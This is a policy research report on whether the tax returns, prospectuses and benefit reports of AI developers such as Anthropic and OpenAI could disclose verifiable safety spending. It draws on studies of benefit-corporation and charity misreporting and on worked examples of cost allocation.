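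The Fund is a wholly owned limited liability company (LLC), so the shares stay within the Anthropic group until the Fund sells them or gives them away. The announcement therefore does not mean that $75 billion has left Anthropic. In future years, the most useful figure will be what the Fund pays to others rather than the value of its shares, which will mostly reflect the stock market.

Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Because this money is their own, it does not count as company spending.

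### Why the Fund probably files no Form 990

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3), the usual kind of American charity, so that it could switch between forms of giving. This is a reasonable motive, because a charity must spend its money on charitable purposes, and a programme that gave money to a broad group of workers, some of them not poor, might not clearly qualify. An LLC can make a donation one year and an investment the next.

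The choice very probably also means that the public will see less. Form 990 is a return for tax-exempt organisations, and Anthropic decided against setting up such an organisation. Under the default federal tax rules, a single-owner LLC counts as part of its owner, so the Fund's income and gifts would go on Anthropic's own corporate tax return, which the IRS keeps confidential.

The Fund could give a university $5 million for safety research without disclosing the recipient, amount or purpose, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would have to disclose all three. The university would report its total contributions in its own Form 990, if it files one, but could withhold the donor's name from the public copy. A researcher tracing Anthropic's safety grants would have to rely on announcements by the company or the recipients.

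Anthropic also says that none of the Anthropic shares in the Fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. A charity of this kind may not support candidates, can do only limited lobbying and must report its lobbying spending. Charity law doesn't place these limits on an LLC, so the promise goes further than the law requires. But without a public return, readers have no routine way to check whether Anthropic keeps it.

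State officials may also have less influence over Anthropic's Fund. Delaware and California could bargain with OpenAI because part of the business belonged to a charity, whose assets had to serve charitable purposes. Anthropic's Fund belongs to a for-profit company, so an attorney general would probably find it harder to demand reports about the Fund or object to a change in its plans.

Anthropic could remove most of these differences by publishing a yearly list of the Fund's grants with names, amounts and purposes, perhaps in the Public Benefit Report. The list would be short. The usual reasons for keeping a safety budget private, such as protecting trade secrets or not helping attackers, hardly apply to donations, because the list would not reveal how the company builds its models.

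## Prospectuses and audited accounts

Anthropic's Form S-1 included the company's first public audited accounts and listed computing costs to the nearest million dollars. US accounting rules did not require Anthropic to disclose how much it spent on safety. Most of the passages about safety that commentators have quoted are warnings about risks to the business.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC on 1 June, filed the public version on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

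### The scale of the spending

Anthropic spent about $34.5 billion running its business in the first nine months of 2026. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of that, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors.

The table below combines several accounts of the filing. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays the 2025 expenses from a draft that Reuters saw. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the computing figure for the first half of 2026, and Sacra is the source for the third quarter. Total operating expenses for 2026 are revenue plus the operating loss.

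| | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating expenses | $12.65 billion | $16.98 billion | $17.52 billion |
| of which computing and infrastructure | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion |
| of which everything else | $5.32 billion | $8.03 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.06 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
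| Audited? | Yes | No | No |

The last row matters because Anthropic has grown so fast. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that only the annual accounts have been audited. Anthropic spent 2.7 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so most of the spending in the filing is unaudited. Audited figures for 2026 should appear in the company's first annual report, due by the end of March 2027. No quarterly report is due before then, because the prospectus already covers the third quarter.

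Anthropic's net loss of $104.0 billion over the nine months is the wrong figure for calculating safety's share of spending. About $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar contracts under which Anthropic owes investors shares. Those shares became more valuable as the company's value rose, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

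The table also leaves out Anthropic's future spending commitments. Its purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and Sacra puts the amount due in the 12 months after 30 September at $69.8 billion. A further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments falls outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Giving safety research 1% of the computing due in those 12 months would cost Anthropic about $700 million, more than 100 times the safety grants that OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2024.

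### Research costs and the computing bill

The table has no row for research and development. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total for each year, so Anthropic's audited accounts should include one. But Sacra, EconoTimes and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) don't quote it. They also don't explain what Anthropic counts as research and development, or give a cost for safety research, testing or safeguards. All three focus on revenue and computing, so the omissions are only weak evidence that the notes to the accounts lack these details.

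The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, sets the general definition of research and development. Research is a planned search for new knowledge that might lead to a new or better product, and development turns that knowledge into a plan or design. Studying how a model arrives at its answers and testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities would normally qualify. Routine checks on a product already on sale do not, so the cost of watching for misuse and banning abusers would probably appear elsewhere in the accounts, as would the pay of staff who work on safety laws.

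Even with Anthropic's research total, a reader couldn't tell how much the company spends on safety, because most of the total presumably pays for making models more capable, and some safety spending isn't in it.

A third problem is that Anthropic reports computing and infrastructure as a separate expense. Sacra points out that this expense covers more than answering customers' requests. It may well include chips used for safety experiments, along with those used to train new models and serve paying users. If so, the research line leaves out what is probably the most expensive part of safety research, and it isn't even an upper limit on safety spending.

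The price of computing also varies with how Anthropic buys it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, which its amended prospectus says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. A safety team's budget could therefore appear to rise sharply between June and September even if the team ran the same experiments in both months.

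Anthropic is also moving from buying cloud services to leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants record cloud services as an expense as the capacity becomes available, but treat leased machines more like an investment and spread the cost, so comparing safety spending in dollars before and after the change could mislead. Hours of chip use would be a better measure, but Strauss and O'Reilly found that the filing does not show how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much is in use. If Anthropic made a promise like OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, outsiders couldn't check it without those figures.

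### Why exact accounts can omit safety

FASB's rules classify costs mainly by type and broad function. A company must know what it paid in salaries and spent on research, but no rule requires it to divide its research spending by purpose.

For financial years starting after 15 December 2026, a new FASB rule will require listed companies to split each main expense line into items such as employee pay and depreciation. Anthropic's annual report for 2027 could therefore show how much of its research cost was pay, but it wouldn't have to show how much of that pay went to people working on safety.

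Another rule could reveal a safety figure, but only if management already tracks safety costs. Since 2024, a listed company has had to disclose significant expenses that are regularly reported to its chief decision-maker, usually the chief executive, and included in the profit figure used to judge the business. If Dario Amodei regularly received a profit report with a large line for safety, a listed Anthropic would have to publish that line. It would not have to publish a safety figure if the report showed only pay, computing and marketing.

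Drug companies often report research costs project by project, because investors value each potential drug separately and SEC staff sometimes ask for the breakdown. Anthropic's investors have less reason to value its safety research separately from the models it improves.

Anthropic has already singled out some items by purpose to help explain changes in its results. It attributed part of its third-quarter loss to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares, and it estimated that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A safety budget would need to be very large, or change very quickly, for Anthropic to single it out too. If Anthropic had doubled a quarterly safety budget of $300 million, the increase would have been 1.7% of its third-quarter expenses, and management could reasonably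 have left it unexplained.

Auditors use a similar threshold. They look for errors big enough to affect an investor's decision, and one common rule of thumb sets that threshold at around 1% of a company's revenue or expenses. On Anthropic's 2025 expenses that would be about $127 million, so an auditor could properly approve accounts that put tens of millions of dollars of safety spending on the wrong line.

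The SEC can require additional disclosures from industries that need them. Oil and gas producers must report their production, the average price they receive and the average cost per barrel, all under common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly want similar reporting from AI developers, based on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and that Anthropic mostly bills by. Their proposal is for investors and would not produce a figure for safety spending. It does show that regulators have chosen not to set a standard measure, although an hour of safety research is much harder to define than a barrel of oil.

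### What legal liability adds

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives investors an unusually strong claim when a registration statement is wrong. People who bought the shares can sue if the document misstated a material fact or omitted a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be liable, as can the auditor for the accounts it approved, unless they show that they took reasonable care.

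*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) describes a company making such a filing as legally bound to tell the whole truth. This overstates the duty, which covers only material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important. A safety budget of $100 million would have been about 0.3% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, so omitting it would probably not mislead anyone about the shares' value.

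General claims are also hard to sue over, because courts often dismiss cases about language too vague for an investor to rely on. An example is the statement on Anthropic's prospectus cover that its benefit-corporation structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility.

Even if a prospectus contained a clear falsehood about safety, only some of the people who might care could recover damages under section 11. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the investor paid, with that price capped at the offer price. Someone harmed by an AI model who owns no shares has no claim under section 11, and an investor whose shares have risen has nothing to recover.

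The SEC's staff may have asked Anthropic about its safety costs while reviewing the drafts. If so, Anthropic's reply might explain how it tracks those costs and why it considered a separate figure unnecessary. The SEC publishes such correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

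Anthropic presents safety to investors partly as an attraction and partly as a cost. The prospectus mentions safety on its cover, before any financial results. Lansing argues that openness about danger is good publicity because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. In the risk factors section, Anthropic warns that any safety-related incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage its business. That risk gives it a commercial reason to spend on safety, even without its duties as a benefit corporation.

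Anthropic describes the downsides most clearly in the passages on regulation. It tells investors that the rules it has lobbied for would also apply to it, and could increase its compliance work, affect how and when it releases models, or slow its growth relative to competitors. Sacra's summary adds that stronger safeguards could limit where Anthropic deploys its models or delay their release.

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic warns more specifically that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Rijo explains that this would trigger extra safety rules. Following them would presumably take staff, computing power and perhaps time before a release, but the passage Rijo quotes includes no cost estimate.

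According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated in the filing that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would put some of this revenue at risk, so the estimate gives a rough upper limit on what turning abusers away might cost. The limit is generous because a breach of commercial terms, such as reselling access, may have little to do with safety. We also can't add the estimate to a total of what Anthropic spent or gave up, because it measures money the company received.

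Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". In Mowshowitz's reading, the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as it can. It mentions the danger to human existence only briefly and treats controlling its models mostly as an ordinary problem.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as limiting what Anthropic will do alone. The company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but wants its other proposals for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. On this reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will expect a long delay to hurt it badly, however much it spends on safety researchers.

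This is in slight tension with Amodei's list of costly decisions, which Mowshowitz accepted as real sacrifices. Both accounts can be true, because they address different audiences. When critics accuse Anthropic of abandoning its mission, Amodei has good reason to emphasise what safety has cost. In a prospectus, the same emphasis might put off people deciding whether to buy shares at $83. The prospectus is probably the better guide to what the company wants shareholders to expect, but neither document is a neutral record of how much profit it would give up.

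### Why the warnings are weak evidence of spending

Parekh counts 94 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing. Lawyers have a reason to make this part long. Warnings are easy to add, and an investor who read a clear one will find it harder to claim later that the company hid the risk, a claim that could be expensive for the company.

Most of the warnings are also conditional. Anthropic could truthfully write that safeguards might delay its models whether it employed ten safety researchers or a thousand, and even if it had never delayed a model. The wording is evidence that the company and its lawyers thought the risk worth mentioning, but readers can't use it to estimate the company's safety budget.

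The statements about past events are more informative. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the organisation have raised concerns about catastrophic risks. It also writes that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less open competitors face. Lansing quotes both passages.

The second helps explain why safety figures are so scarce. If a regulator can use a published number against the company that published it, but not against a rival that published nothing, the safest course is to withhold the number unless everyone must disclose. Anthropic may be exaggerating how much its openness has hurt it, but the incentive is real and applies equally to companies with large and small safety budgets.

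Outsiders can check Anthropic's computing deals better than its safety claims because the other company in each deal may disclose it too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses such disclosures to trace parts of Anthropic's finances. Amazon's quarterly report shows the $8.0 billion it invested in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. A filing by the data centre company TeraWulf records a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky. The method has gaps, since a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. It reveals much less about internal safety research because no supplier knows what Anthropic's researchers did with the chips.

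### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, the owner of xAI, filed a confidential draft in April 2026 and published its registration statement on 20 May, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. SpaceX listed in June, five months before Anthropic. Its accounts cover rockets and satellites as well as AI, so a reader has to isolate the AI business before looking for safety costs within it. If SpaceX's management judges the AI business separately, accounting rules require the company to report that business's results separately, but they don't require it to break out safety costs.

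Dividing xAI's safety spending by SpaceX's total computing costs could make xAI look less committed to safety than it was, because some of the chips SpaceX pays for may run Claude, a competitor's model. Dina reports that agreements with xAI could supply Anthropic with up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029.

OpenAI filed its draft registration statement on 8 June 2026, according to *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). The draft remains confidential. Under the SEC's policy, a company must make its registration statement public at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, and Anthropic left exactly 15 days. If OpenAI does the same, outsiders will have 15 days to look for its safety costs before the presentations begin. Companies must also publish their earlier confidential drafts, so readers will be able to see whether OpenAI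 changed its wording on safety during the SEC staff's review.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have already become public outside the SEC's files, and that they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's grants that year, about $41 million, equaled roughly 0.12% of those costs.

Strauss and O'Reilly expect Anthropic's filing to set a precedent for other AI developers that go public. That precedent could make OpenAI less likely to disclose a safety spending figure. Its lawyers can point out that Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion under rules that required no such figure, and OpenAI would take on extra legal risk by being the first to publish one.

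## Studies of how reliably nonprofits and benefit corporations report

AI developers publish too few safety figures for anyone to study their accuracy. The closest evidence comes from other benefit corporations and from charities, and most of it is discouraging. Most early benefit corporations published no report, and many charities understated their fundraising costs on their tax returns.

### Counting the missing benefit reports

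Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for the yearly reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Twenty-three of them had closed, merged or become inactive. Only eight of the other 100 had a report, though Murray had expected 30% to 60% to have one.

In July 2014, Murray searched every page of the 76 companies' websites. Murray also contacted the 24 companies without a website, all within one week so that word would not spread and prompt companies to rush out a report. Two replied, and both admitted they had no report. Leaving out the 22 that never answered would raise the reporting rate only to about 10%.

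Many of these companies were very small, and some did not know the law. One told Murray that it had no report because it was still a pilot project without revenue, but the law has no such exemption. Enforcement was also weak, since none of the four states required companies to file the report with the government, and none set a specific penalty for failing to produce one. Some larger companies, including the clothing maker Patagonia, did produce reports.

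Cetindamar (2018), in *Designed by law*, studied 151 companies that became benefit corporations between 2010 and 2012. Fifteen (about 10%) had posted a report online, and another 19 emailed one when asked, for a total of 34 (23%). Cetindamar gives a rate of 27% after excluding companies that had dissolved or were about to, but the paper's table lists more of those companies than the calculation excludes. Dividing by the 106 companies that the table counts as active gives a rate of about 32%.

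The higher rate is weak evidence that companies were doing better than Murray found. All four of Murray's states are in Cetindamar's sample, so the two studies probably share many companies. Companies may also have written some of the emailed reports after receiving the request, a problem Murray's one-week limit was meant to avoid.

Cetindamar also read the 34 reports. Half had five pages or fewer, and a quarter contained only general statements. About five companies (14%) gave a detailed account of their activities with plenty of data. Twenty-three used the standard of B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies and campaigned for benefit corporation laws. B Lab scores make companies easier to compare but don't show whether a company delivered the particular benefit named in its charter. Murray found a company that had listed "John Franco" as its third-party standard, and no official was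 responsible for checking who that was.

Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, made the largest count, checking the websites of 1,530 companies identified by B Lab and the state of Minnesota. Most had no published report, and many had no website. The companies with excellent reports either had cared about social responsibility before they changed their legal form or had B Lab certification. This suggests that the law did little to make reluctant companies report well.

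It is unclear whether compliance has improved. Murray believed that rates were rising by 2015, partly because people in the field had heard about the results. The Wilburns' count makes a large improvement by 2019 seem unlikely, but none of the three studies followed the same companies over time. Some states have stronger penalties. Minnesota revokes the status of a company that fails to file, and New Hampshire warns companies of possible dissolution after they miss two reporting cycles, according to NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle*. These penalties probably do more to get companies to file than to make their reports informative.

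### What researchers can see of Delaware and listed companies

Nobody can repeat Murray's count for Delaware, where companies may keep their benefit statements private, so researchers have had to use other documents. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) uses the charters of all 19 PBCs that were or had been listed, excluding shell companies set up to buy other businesses. It compares them with the charters of ordinary listed companies of similar size, 359 charters in all.

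Some of the PBCs had added several provisions that strengthened their commitment to their public benefit, others had added none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more experience with PBCs tended to have stronger charters. Dammann therefore thinks some of the weak charters reflect inexperience, and he advises regulators to hold back while practice develops. The study covers what companies promised in their charters and does not examine whether they reported honestly.

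In *Will Public Benefit Companies Commit Securities Fraud?*, Park (2025) examined recent court cases claiming that listed PBCs had misled their investors. According to Heminway's (2025) *Foreword* to a collection of articles on benefit corporations, Park concluded that listed PBCs may misrepresent their business for the same financial reasons as other listed companies. These are allegations against a few companies, so we can't use them to estimate how common misreporting is.

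Heminway also describes work by Sung Eun Kim on "purpose washing", in which a company exaggerates its social purpose. Kim worries about executives whose pay depends on social and environmental targets, because they gain when the company appears to meet them, and calls for research on whether such pay leads to real improvements. Researchers have studied a similar incentive in charities for much longer.

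### Why charities understate the cost of raising money

Donors and charity-rating groups often judge a charity by its programme ratio, the share of its spending that goes on its charitable work. On Form 990, managers divide costs among programmes, management and fundraising, so they have considerable control over the ratio. For example, if an employee runs a food bank in the morning and writes to donors in the afternoon, managers have to decide how to split the salary between programmes and fundraising.

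GAO's *Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a charity that pays $1 million for a mailing that both educates the public and asks for money. Ninety of the letter's 100 lines are educational, so dividing the cost by line count puts $900,000 under programmes. But if $750,000 of the fee paid for a list of likely donors, it makes more sense to put at least that much under fundraising, which leaves at most $250,000 for programmes. At the time, neither the IRS nor the accounting bodies required or prohibited any particular method of dividing the cost.

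The IRS was unlikely to question a charity that chose a flattering method of reporting its expenses. It examined only 0.43% of charities' returns in 2001, and nobody had measured how accurate the expense figures were. That examination rate is more than 20 years old, but most of the research below covers returns from around the same period.

The easiest warning sign to spot is a charity that receives donations but reports no cost of raising them. Estimates of how many charities do this vary widely, depending on which organisations are counted. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game*, the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, looked at charities by the size of their donations. The Scripps Howard News Service later counted all nonprofits above a certain budget, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

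| Who counted | Which organisations | Share reporting no fundraising cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Charities with public donations, 1994 to 1998 | 64% |
| GAO | The same, without those that reported costs for special events | 34.8% |
| Urban Institute | Charities with more than $5 million from private sources, 1997 and 1998 | Nearly 25% |
| Scripps Howard | All nonprofits with yearly budgets of at least $1 million | 41% |

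Some of these zeros are accurate. A small charity may rely on volunteers, and a nonprofit funded by fees may never ask for donations. But *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) found that inappropriate reporting explained at least some of the zeros. Some organisations that reported zero were visibly raising money online. Misreporting was more common where donations or managers' pay depended more on the reported figures. This correlation is consistent with managers responding to incentives, but it can't establish what any particular manager intended.

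Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006), in *Misreporting Fundraising*, used a more direct check. Some states require professional telemarketers to report how much they raise for each client and how much they keep. The researchers matched these reports, from eight states, with about 4,000 yearly returns from 1,382 nonprofits. In 27% of cases, the nonprofit appeared to have left the telemarketer's fee out of its expenses. In another 9%, it seemed to have put part of the fee under programmes or management.

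Either method can greatly change a charity's ratio. In the researchers' example, a telemarketer raises $25,000 for a small charity and keeps $18,750. Under the correct rules, 58% of the charity's spending goes on programmes. If the charity reports only the $6,250 it received, the share rises to 69%. If it reports the whole fee but assigns half of it to programmes, the share is 66%.

Keating and her colleagues blamed a lack of accounting skill more than dishonesty. The nonprofits that left out the fee were much smaller than the others, and those with the worst telemarketing deals, which had the most to hide, were no more likely to leave it out. The researchers could match only 43% of their yearly telemarketing records to a tax return, so the rates may not hold for all nonprofits that use telemarketers. A three-year project by the Urban Institute and Indiana University similarly found that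 charities sometimes hid fundraising costs deliberately but just as often lacked the means to track them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns*.

Another innocent explanation is that a related organisation pays the charity's staff, and under the form's rules the cost appears in that organisation's accounts instead. *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) found that charities supported by related organisations were more likely than other charities to report no fundraising or administrative costs. This explanation applies closely to OpenAI, because the cost of its safety research stayed in its subsidiaries' accounts.

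### How much auditors and oversight help

Audits seem to make nonprofits' reporting more reliable. In Keating and her colleagues' main sample, an audited nonprofit was about 34 percentage points more likely to report its telemarketing income properly than a similar nonprofit without an audit. The evidence on other outside accountants is mixed. Krishnan and colleagues found less misreporting where a charity used one, while Keating and colleagues found no significant difference after controlling for audits. An accountant who fills in a form from the manager's figures may do less checking than an auditor.

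Krishnan and colleagues found that a clearer accounting standard also made misreporting less likely. The accounting profession issued the standard in 1998 for activities that combine fundraising with other work. It allows a charity to report part of the cost as something other than fundraising only if the activity's purpose, audience and content all meet set tests.

Yetman and Yetman (2004), in *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations*, found that charities under closer oversight produced better financial reports. A well-run charity may both welcome oversight and keep good books, so some of the apparent benefit in all these results may come from good management. Telfer School of Management's *Getting to the bottom of financial disclosure issues in the not-for-profit sector* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. A researcher named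 Chen tested 189 nonprofit directors and found that they monitored managers more closely when expense disclosures were more transparent.

Efforts to stop one kind of misreporting may encourage another. Ling and Roberts (2025), in *Identical Ratios*, studied 4,063 fairly large nonprofits between 2003 and 2015, in years when their total spending changed by at least 5%. A change that large should usually alter the programme ratio, yet in 23% of cases the ratio stayed almost identical. This was more common where donors paid attention to the ratio, where executives' pay depended on it and where state regulation was strict. Earlier research had found that strict regulation made charities less likely to report zero fundraising costs, so some managers may have switched to a method that regulators were not looking for.

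Most of the nonprofits with suspiciously steady ratios had adjusted several types of cost at once. They adjusted costs that managers can divide fairly freely, such as salaries, office expenses and travel, and mostly left legal and accounting fees alone, because the IRS's instructions limit which categories those can go in. Some of these nonprofits may have applied the same percentages every year without thinking about it, so a steady ratio is a reason to ask questions but is far from proof of manipulation.

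### What carries over to AI developers

The studies found that benefit corporations often published nothing, whereas the charities usually filed their returns but got some of the figures wrong. Both groups had a lot of freedom over what to report and tended to use it in ways that suited them. The evidence that they did so is much stronger for charities, because researchers could compare their returns with telemarketers' reports. Researchers rarely had anything to compare with benefit corporations' reports, and a thin report may reflect a lack of effort rather than an attempt to flatter the company.

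An AI developer that published a safety figure would face the same problem as the charities. Suppose it spends $10 million on a round of training that teaches a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to write better software. If 60% of the training examples concern dangerous requests, allocating the cost by number of examples gives $6 million for safety. If the software exercises are longer and use 90% of the computing time, allocating it by computing time gives only $1 million. Both methods are defensible, and a company that wanted to look careful would prefer to count examples.

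For now, AI developers are probably less tempted to overstate safety spending than charities are to overstate programme spending, because donors can compare charities' programme ratios but developers don't publish their safety budgets. The incentive would grow if customers, job applicants or regulators started to compare those budgets. Investors might prefer to hear that the money went to products, and a developer could truthfully describe the same model training as safety work in a public benefit report and as product development in a prospectus.

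Delaware also sets no specific penalty for an empty benefit statement, just as the four states in Murray's study set none for a missing report. Anthropic has done better than most companies in those early samples, with 12 pages of assessment, while half of Cetindamar's reports had five pages or fewer in total. But Anthropic chose its own measures, and the comparison is slightly too favorable because of its size, since many of those companies could barely afford a lawyer.

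Many small charities misreported because they did not understand the rules, but a company with billions of dollars in revenue can't plausibly say the same. It should therefore make fewer crude mistakes, such as leaving out a whole fee. It could still make subtler adjustments, since the larger nonprofits in Ling and Roberts's study were more likely to adjust several types of cost together. An AI developer would also have many more shared costs to divide than any charity in that sample.

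OpenAI and Anthropic also have professional auditors, but audits worked for the telemarketing fees partly because a clear rule required nonprofits to report everything the telemarketer raised and to list the fee as an expense. No such rule exists for safety spending, so an auditor would have no standard to hold a developer to.

Reporters and former employees watch AI developers far more closely than anyone watches a typical charity, which makes a false claim riskier. They challenged OpenAI over its promise of 20% of its computing power, but they could do so because OpenAI had given a number. A developer that says only that it invests heavily in safety gives them much less to check.

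## Whether these filings could carry a verifiable safety figure

No tax, corporate or securities rule stops an AI developer from publishing what it spends on safety. Nonprofits that do only safety work already report a total that outsiders can check. A company that also sells AI products would first have to write down which costs it counts as safety spending, because totals calculated in good faith for the same company can differ by a factor of three. An accountant could then confirm that the company had counted costs as it said it would, but not that the spending had improved safety.

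### A nonprofit that does only safety work

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It spent $8,234,524 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a digest of its Form 990. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* lists its mission as advancing scientific methods for assessing catastrophic risks from AI. METR reported no income from selling services, and 99.7% of its revenue came from contributions. Its safety work doesn't have to be separated from a commercial product, so the whole $8.2 million counts as safety spending on almost any definition.

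Outsiders can check this total fairly well. About half of it is pay, and the return lists the best-paid staff by name. METR works from Berkeley, and its revenue of $13.6 million was far above the $2 million at which California requires an audit.

Even this figure is slightly incomplete, because METR's expenses exclude a total of $457,601 that related organisations paid to six of the people listed. METR started 2024 with no net assets, since its net assets at the end of the year exactly equalled its surplus for the year, so the six were probably moving over from an earlier employer. Including all their outside pay would raise the total by less than 6%.

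OpenAI's nonprofit reported a total of $7.8 million, similar to METR's for the same year. But only METR's total is a usable safety figure, because METR's own staff do its safety work.

### One developer, four honest totals

Suppose a hypothetical AI developer sells a popular model. In one year it spends $450 million on staff who work only on safety, $300 million on computing for their experiments, and $500 million on security and monitoring for misuse. It spends another $1,200 million on dual-purpose training, which makes the model both safer and more useful to customers.

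| What the developer counts as safety spending | Total |
|---|---|
| Dedicated staff and computing | $750 million |
| The same, plus monitoring and security | $1,250 million |
| The same, plus half the dual-purpose training | $1,850 million |
| The same, plus all the dual-purpose training | $2,450 million |

The largest total is over three times the smallest, although the developer has done the same work in every row. Dual-purpose training accounts for $1,200 million of the $1,700 million difference, so the rule for dividing its cost affects the total more than all the other choices together.

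Counting half is simple but arbitrary. Cost accountants often divide a shared cost by estimating what each purpose would have cost alone. Suppose the developer could have trained a purely commercial model for $1,000 million, and that the safety training alone would have cost $500 million. Doing both together cost $1,200 million, because they share data, staff and chips. Several methods are then defensible:

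| Method | Safety's share of the training | Total, with dedicated work, monitoring and security |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of adding safety to the commercial model | $200 million | $1,450 million |
| Midpoint between the extra cost and the cost of safety alone | $350 million | $1,600 million |
| In proportion to what each purpose would cost alone | $400 million | $1,650 million |
| Cost of safety alone | $500 million | $1,750 million |

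The extra cost is closest to what critics of AI developers usually want to know, but it is hard to check because the $1,000 million and the $500 million are estimates for training that never took place. The developer's own engineers would have to supply them.

An all-or-nothing rule is cruder but easier to apply. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular reports on how AI companies use their computing power. They would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward a broad definition, because they think missing work that speeds up AI progress is much worse than including some that doesn't.

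Both proposals aim to slow AI development by limiting capabilities research, so it makes sense for them to define that research broadly. The same rule would give a cautious minimum for safety spending. The invented developer could report at most $1,250 million, and less if some of its safety researchers' experiments also improved the product.

A rule that excluded all work with commercial value would be too strict. Anthropic's safety research also has commercial value, so the company might have almost no safety spending to report. If any public benefit were enough for a cost to count as safety spending, Anthropic could report most of its training budget.

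The rule therefore has to depend on something the company records, such as which team a person belongs to or what purpose the staff wrote down before a training run began. The developer could also publish all four amounts instead of one total, explain each in a paragraph, and let readers add them up. Readers could then dispute the $1,200 million without doubting the $450 million.

### What developers have volunteered

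The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sends them a questionnaire before each round of grading. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has 34 questions, none of them about how much a company spends on safety. In the closest question, the institute asks for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team, with each person counted once, and asks companies to distinguish immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's rules, from longer-term research.

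Anthropic answered by naming its teams for alignment science, interpretability, red teaming and safeguards "and more". It gave no staff numbers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI responded to an earlier edition of the survey, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the winter edition. The institute asked the same questions both times, so even a company that answered all of them would have disclosed a headcount but no budget. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again has a section of nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, where a question about spending would fit naturally.

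Anthropic published the most useful voluntary figure so far in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

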